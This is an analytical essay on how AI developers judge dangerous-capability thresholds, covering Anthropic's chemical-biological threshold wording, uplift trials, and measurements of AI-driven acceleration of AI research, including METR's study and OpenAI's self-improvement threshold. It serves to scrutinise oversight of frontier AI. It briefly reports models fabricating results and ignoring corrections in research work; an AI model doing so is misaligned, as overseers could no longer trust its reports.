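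But the new threshold, read literally, also leaves out models that speed up a programme without replacing a missing specialist. If a programme already employs the specialists it needs, a model that lets them finish in two years instead of ten could well count as significant help, and the 2025 wording explicitly mentioned speeding up existing work. Zvi considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

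Opus 4 would be below the threshold under any of these wordings. The expert who tested it for ASL-4 found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which was far from the threshold.

In June 2026, a month before version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That nearly meets the older wording of the threshold, leaving open only whether the help extends to novel weapons of the required severity. The verdict is much easier to defend under the new wording, because Anthropic also found that the model had poor strategic judgement, and a team could hardly use it in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic would probably have reached the same verdict under either wording, but an outsider who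 took the older wording literally could reasonably have concluded that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2.

Anthropic changed the threshold soon after a close call, which is awkward timing. The close call was not necessarily the reason, and a vague threshold is worth improving whenever somebody finds a better wording. Zvi expects any leading developer to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a threshold had been crossed if a model is obviously risky but technically below it. He wants a much higher bar for changing the rules, especially while a verdict is pending. Anthropic could have answered much of this criticism by publishing its verdict on one model under both the old and new wordings, as METR did with its three rules for cheating.

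Other developers define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "High" threshold in biology at meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes GPT-4, so help that GPT-4 could already give might count under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. Version 3.0 of Google's framework bases its threshold on whether a model's help to actors with low to medium resources would lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google also has alert thresholds for biology, as it does for cyber, so its reports can contain a warning with no direct equivalent in Anthropic's.

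Similar results led to different conclusions in spring 2025. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its threshold, although the model matched or outperformed experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests. Anthropic had mixed results for Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model had reached Anthropic's threshold. Developers share some tests, including the virology questions with images. But Anthropic used the strictest version of that test, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so Anthropic's scores are comparable only with those of developers that used the same version.

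### Verdicts without a stated trigger

Zvi complains in his discussion of the Mythos 5.2 card that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up a little, and then decides by feel. He agrees that the model doesn't cross CB-2 and thinks most such decisions have been good, but he wants to know what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

The main exercise for Mythos 5.2 had two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and one involving rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. If participants had 16 hours (two working days) in both rounds, the speed-up rose from about four times to more than seven. But no report, for this model or an earlier one, has scored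 more than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic hasn't named a time estimate or feasibility score that would have changed its verdict.

A model that writes longer reports may get a higher estimate of working days, because people would take longer to reproduce the extra text and analysis. The graders may also have changed between rounds, though blind grading of old and new reports together would deal with that.

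Anthropic argues for relying on judgement because the field is moving too fast for anything else. The company writes in its policy that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and accepts that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good one. The results for Opus 4 support part of this case. Even the older Sonnet 3.7 exceeded the criterion on the image questions, the human grading of the knowledge questions was unreliable, and models could score well on some computational tasks by looking up published answers. A company that had committed itself to those criteria would have had to follow them or break its commitment.

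The assessment of Mythos 5.2 also supports relying on judgement. It found that the model cited papers with only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. These findings are much better evidence of whether the model could replace a specialist than the estimate of 15 working days.

Still, Anthropic could state a trigger and also use expert judgement. Before testing begins, it could announce that it will treat CB-2 as crossed if, say, a team without specialists produces a report that most graders rate at 6 out of 10 or higher for feasibility. If the experts then thought the trigger misleading, Anthropic could override it and explain why. Readers would at least know that the verdict differed from the one the trigger implied, as they do for the planning trial with Opus 4.

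Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2. They were less satisfied with how the company reached that conclusion, which relied heavily on a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous improvement, a majority of three would recognise it 78% of the time, and a majority of nine would do so 90% of the time. Adding experts would help less if they all tended to miss the same improvements.

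The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not gotten the model's best performance on an automated RNA design task. The model could use a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the public price, along with a graphics processor and two hours of tool use. Human participants had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the reviewers' estimate of $150 to $250 an hour. Models often do better on difficult tasks with larger budgets, as AISI found in its cyber tests, so a low score under this limit is weak support for a rule-out. Anthropic had introduced the task with Opus 4.8 in May, and the reviewers knew of no newer automated test for CB-2.

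They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given outsiders an early version to test for other risks. The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had both included red teaming with CAISI. Having someone outside the company assess the same evidence becomes more useful as a verdict depends more on judgement.

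### A trial with an endpoint set in advance

In the laboratory trial with 153 novices that CSIS cites, by contrast, the researchers decided beforehand that the main result would be whether participants completed the whole procedure. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial couldn't detect even a large effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs roughly from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI might have nearly doubled the completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group.

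A later analysis of the separate tasks within the procedure suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval also included the possibility of no effect. Small gains on each task can compound. If a procedure has four stages and people succeed at each 40% of the time, about 2.6% complete all four. If AI raises the rate to 56% per stage, which is 1.4 times as high, nearly 10% do. The main result doesn't show such an increase, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

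In its August Risk Report, Anthropic cites a 1.42-fold uplift from a study of 2025 models, apparently the same analysis. Zvi isn't very worried by uplift of that size, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He worries about speed-ups of ten times or more, and above all about models that let people do things they couldn't have done at all. A ratio can hide these new abilities. If no participants succeed without AI and some succeed with it, the ratio is infinite or undefined, however few they are.

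The endpoint kept the researchers from choosing the more alarming or the more reassuring measure after seeing the data. But it didn't specify what completion rate would warrant stronger safeguards. Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4 did have such thresholds, but it tested only written plans, which the company considers a much weaker proxy for real-world danger. A laboratory trial with a danger threshold set in advance would be more informative than either, but developers would probably have released newer models by the time researchers had recruited and trained several hundred novices.

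## AI research automation criteria in successive developer reports

Anthropic has a numerical threshold for another danger, the automation of AI research, which AI crosses by doubling the pace of AI progress. Evaluators can still disagree about whether AI has crossed it, because they can measure progress in several ways and compare it with several earlier periods. In November 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and a filing for investors, released a day apart, appeared to give opposite answers to that question.

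Developers worry about this ability because AI that speeds up AI development could bring every other dangerous capability sooner, before anyone has prepared safeguards.

### Research tasks with pass marks

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes the company's explanation that it had split an older threshold to create them. A model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is the growth in training computation, counting better algorithms as extra computation.

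To see how close its models were to meeting its AI research automation criteria, Anthropic used research tasks as well as the hard SWE-bench problems. It had estimated how many hours an expert would need to reach a given score on each task. In one task, the model must speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic equated an average fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4 achieved about threefold in May 2025, Opus 4.5 16.5-fold that November, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026.

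The pass mark was therefore useful for about half a year. After that, scores kept rising, but Anthropic had no human equivalent for them. The work required doesn't grow in proportion to the speed-up, because the easy improvements come first and an expert might need days for the last few. A 52-fold speed-up therefore can't be read as 13 times the work of a fourfold one.

In another task, the model speeds up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on AI chips. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, that model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, but only with an experimental harness that more than doubled its result in the standard setup. Its standard result was therefore below 214-fold, so whether it passed the 40-hour mark depended on the harness.

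Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for this threshold. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview exceeded top human performance on all of the automated research tasks, and that the suite no longer distinguished between models. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't replace its researchers. That's reasonable, because each task has a clear goal and a score that a program can check, while researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth trying. But Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, so it needed other evidence.

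### Asking the staff

Anthropic had already begun to survey its employees. For the Opus 4.5 card, it asked 18 heavy users of its coding tool whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, and none thought so. Their median estimate of how much the model increased their productivity was about twofold, but the mean was more than threefold, so a few high estimates raised the average considerably.

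For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved the software around it. Five gave answers suggesting that it could, or had an even chance. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher in that time.

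The follow-up may well have made the answers more accurate. But Anthropic contacted only those who had given the alarming answer, so it would not have corrected the answer of a sceptic who had misunderstood the question. The sample is also very small. Even if 16 people chosen at random all say no, up to 17% of the staff could say yes (the upper end of a 95% interval).

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial shows that people can be wrong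 even about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic had also shared unpublished evidence, including results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much the February conclusion depended on the survey.

In the next survey, for Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The others cited its difficulty managing ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. The increase from none in the previous survey to one is far too small to show a trend. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's card relied partly on worked examples in which the model fell short of human researchers, grouped under headings such as fabrication, ignored corrections and skipping an easy check. These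 examples are more informative than a survey because readers can judge how serious each failing is. But they don't show how often the failings occur, and a company could find several in any heavily used model.

METR's other objection to the February report was that its argument did not account for AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it. A company's research could move twice as fast as before even if the company had no AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job.

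### What has to double

In its later cards, Anthropic treats this possibility as part of the same threshold. Models can cross it by fully automating AI research or by dramatically accelerating it, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the pace of progress. The August 2026 Risk Report, as SiliconANGLE quotes it, describes "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said it had not met this threshold but was less confident of this than before.

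The August wording changes the baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy explained dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, made in one year. That baseline has fixed dates, but it doesn't separate AI's contribution from everything else that has changed since 2018. The August wording compares progress with its pace before AI sped it up, which is closer to what Anthropic wants to know but requires deciding when AI began to help. If AI had already made progress 5% faster, on average, during the baseline period, a measured acceleration of 1.9 times would really be about 2.0 times.

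The choice of baseline can easily change the result. In METR's January time horizons, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. Measured against the longer series, the pace of progress had already more than doubled by the start of 2026, whatever the cause.

Progress is also different from productivity. Experiments need computing power, and faster programmers still have to wait for results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up all of Anthropic's staff fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic likewise says that a fourfold productivity gain doesn't amount to a doubling of progress. If Redwood's relationship is a power law, with labour sped up by a factor $L$, then

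$$\text{acceleration of progress}=L^{a},\qquad a=\frac{\ln 1.75}{\ln 4}\approx 0.40$$

Under this formula, progress doubles only when staff become about 5.6 times as productive. Redwood didn't believe that Mythos Preview had made staff four times as productive, and guessed 1.55 times instead, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. These are rough guesses, but they show why a productivity survey can't be compared directly with a threshold for progress.

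Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, provided each line was as good and as concise as before. That is a large assumption, because AI models often write longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, a twofold gain implies an acceleration factor of only about 1.3 under Redwood's relationship.

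Crossing the threshold has fairly mild consequences for Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims for security, alignment and safeguards. It describes these goals as ambitious and says they aren't hard commitments. Determining whether a model has crossed the threshold is therefore mostly useful for tracking how fast AI is advancing.

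### Measuring the pace with an index

Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more agentic and coding tasks, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on progress in mathematics. If so, Anthropic's version is more relevant to AI research, but it may also rise faster than a broader index would.

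The calculation fits one line to the scores of Anthropic's best models before a given date and another to the scores after it. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the earlier slope at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

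| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Opus 5.5 card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 card, autumn 2026 | 1.7 |
| METR's study, November 2026 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Mythos 5.2 card, November 2026 | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

None of these figures describes the model whose card contains it. The 1.7 times figure in the Haiku 5.5 card, for example, is Anthropic's overall pace at about the time it published the card, not a speedup caused by Haiku 5.5.

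The first row has the highest numbers, but Anthropic didn't think that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. It attributed the upward bend to advances by its human researchers and described the bend as a one-time jump. With only one model above the old line, nobody could have told a one-time jump from a steeper trend. Suppose the index had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Six months after the change, a one-time jump of 5.8 points would give a total gain of 12.6 points, and a trend 1.9 times as steep would give 12.9. After a full year, the totals would be 19.4 and 25.8, which are easier to tell apart.

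Results from later models fitted the steeper trend better. In July, Anthropic still reported that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and didn't cross the threshold for acceleration. According to the online post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, the August Risk Report showed capabilities growing faster than a straight line, but by less than the required doubling. By Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that a change of slope fitted its scores better than the jump it had reported earlier.

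### Models that Anthropic hasn't released

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its study on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, it got 1.9 when the Haiku 5.5 card had 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Axios had reported in August that the company didn't plan to release Model 2, although it seemed more powerful than the best Mythos model at the time. Zvi puts Model 2's lead over that Mythos model at 1.5 points on Anthropic's index, about 40 days of progress at the old rate.

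Small differences in scores can change the acceleration estimate. With an earlier slope of 13.6 points a year, a 1.7-fold acceleration means a gain of 23.1 points over the following year, and a 1.9-fold acceleration means 25.8 points. A single strong model at the end of the series could account for most of that 2.7-point difference. Discussing METR's study, Zvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that Mythos Preview was a one-time step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that claim very hard to defend.

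METR was right to include unreleased models, since the threshold concerns how fast Anthropic is advancing, and the company can use a model for research long before customers can. An estimate based only on released models will lag whenever progress is speeding up. The distinction between released and unreleased models is also temporary. Zvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3, so a model METR counted as unreleased was public a few days later.

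An evaluator has to treat old and new models alike. If the early part of the series contains only released models, dated by their release, and the recent part contains internal ones, dated by the end of their training, the recent models will appear too early relative to the older ones. With a typical gap of two months between the end of training and release, a year's worth of progress would seem to take ten months, and a steady trend would show an acceleration by a factor of 1.2.

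### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration that AI causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the current acceleration. It concluded that AI probably accounted for most of it, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR estimated AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

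Without any acceleration, the ratio would be 1, so the gain to divide up is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of it, the acceleration attributable to AI is

$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)=1.72$$

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the best estimate of its contribution is about 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 becomes 1.4 to 2.4, which still includes 2. At that share, the total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 for AI's part alone to amount to a doubling. The best estimate would fall to about 1.5 if AI's share were 60%, and would still be only 1.9 if it were 100%.

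A weakness of this calculation is that it combines an average since October 2025 (the 1.9) with a figure for the present (the 80%). If the pace had risen steadily from its old level over that year, it would have had to reach 2.8 times that level by the end to average 1.9, and the speed-up due to AI would then be about 2.4 times. METR's own estimate of the pace in October 2026 is lower, at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Attributing 80% of that gain to AI gives a speed-up of 1.8 times, with a range from about 1.2 to 2.6.

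METR's interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but also with many other figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier had been about half as large. By Redwood's relationship, twelvefold productivity would mean progress at 2.7 times the old rate, well over the threshold. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The rise from twofold for Opus 4.5 to twelvefold a year later also isn't reliable evidence of a sixfold improvement, because the figures come from different groups of people and different kinds of poll.

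METR gives two more reasons why 1.9 might be too high. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI may be improving less at the rest of research. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

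Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, data on training computation and algorithms, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on the missing material. Some do. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

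Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the argument also serves Anthropic's interest in protecting its secrets. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

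### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. In the system card, which Zvi quotes, Anthropic said it believed its own use of the model wasn't doubling the overall pace of its AI research.

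Anthropic's case relied partly on the model's limitations as a researcher. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and concluded that it probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, though METR was not certain. It also found the model substantially better than its predecessor on verifiable tasks. According to Anthropic, the early version solved a clear majority of the problems in an internal benchmark, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. That version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so METR's findings may overstate the released model's abilities. Zvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay under a factor of two, but he has no direct evidence for this.

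His main objection is that Anthropic can't rule out a doubling and therefore has to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic estimates an acceleration of 1.88, with an interval that reaches 2.28, and when it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits gave an acceleration of 2 or more. He also considers the limitations that Anthropic lists fairly easy to overcome.

He's right that 32 refits in 100 are far too many to rule out overall acceleration, but those refits appear to include acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of it, only refits of 2.25 or more would meet the threshold. Only about three in 100 can be that high, because 2.28 is the upper end of the 95% interval. The true chance is higher because AI's share is uncertain. On the published figures, Anthropic's belief that AI hadn't yet doubled its pace was more likely true than false, but the figures couldn't rule out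 a doubling.

This matters less than it seems because the policy's threshold applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, the company updated its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The update said Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

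The card and the filing can both be correct, since the card concerns the effect of one model and the filing concerns where the company is heading. But someone who read only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. If expecting future models to meet the threshold is enough, the company could arguably have made the same determination earlier, perhaps when it decided that its trend had changed slope. Zvi accepts that future models will meet the threshold and maintains that Anthropic has already met it.

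### OpenAI's High level for self-improvement

In the same month, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model meets this threshold if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The definition doesn't include a test score, so OpenAI has to choose indicators of what such an assistant could do.

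| Threshold | What AI has to achieve | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Double the company's pace of progress | Before AI sped up progress |
| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a capable engineer would | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cut the time for a generation of models to a fifth, for several months | Progress in 2024 |

OpenAI can also treat Critical as reached if a model is a superhuman research scientist, without waiting for the speed-up.

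OpenAI's High threshold concerns research labour, whereas Anthropic's concerns the rate of progress. If a good assistant for every researcher doubled the available labour, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast by Redwood's relationship, well short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. By the same relationship, the 1.72-fold acceleration that METR's figures attribute to AI would require staff to be nearly four times as productive. If those figures are roughly right, Anthropic's best models probably met OpenAI's High definition before Anthropic said that it had met its own.

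Astra's positive verdict doesn't show that it is better at AI research than Mythos 5.2, whose card contains a negative one, because the two companies use different definitions and baselines. A model can also fall short of OpenAI's standard simply because OpenAI's researchers find it awkward to use. Comparing Astra with Sol is more informative because OpenAI applied the same definition to both, and the comparison would be better still if OpenAI gave them the same tasks, harness and token budget. To make the two companies' verdicts comparable, OpenAI could publish how fast its own models, including unreleased ones, have improved on an index with a stated baseline, and Anthropic could judge its models by OpenAI's definition.
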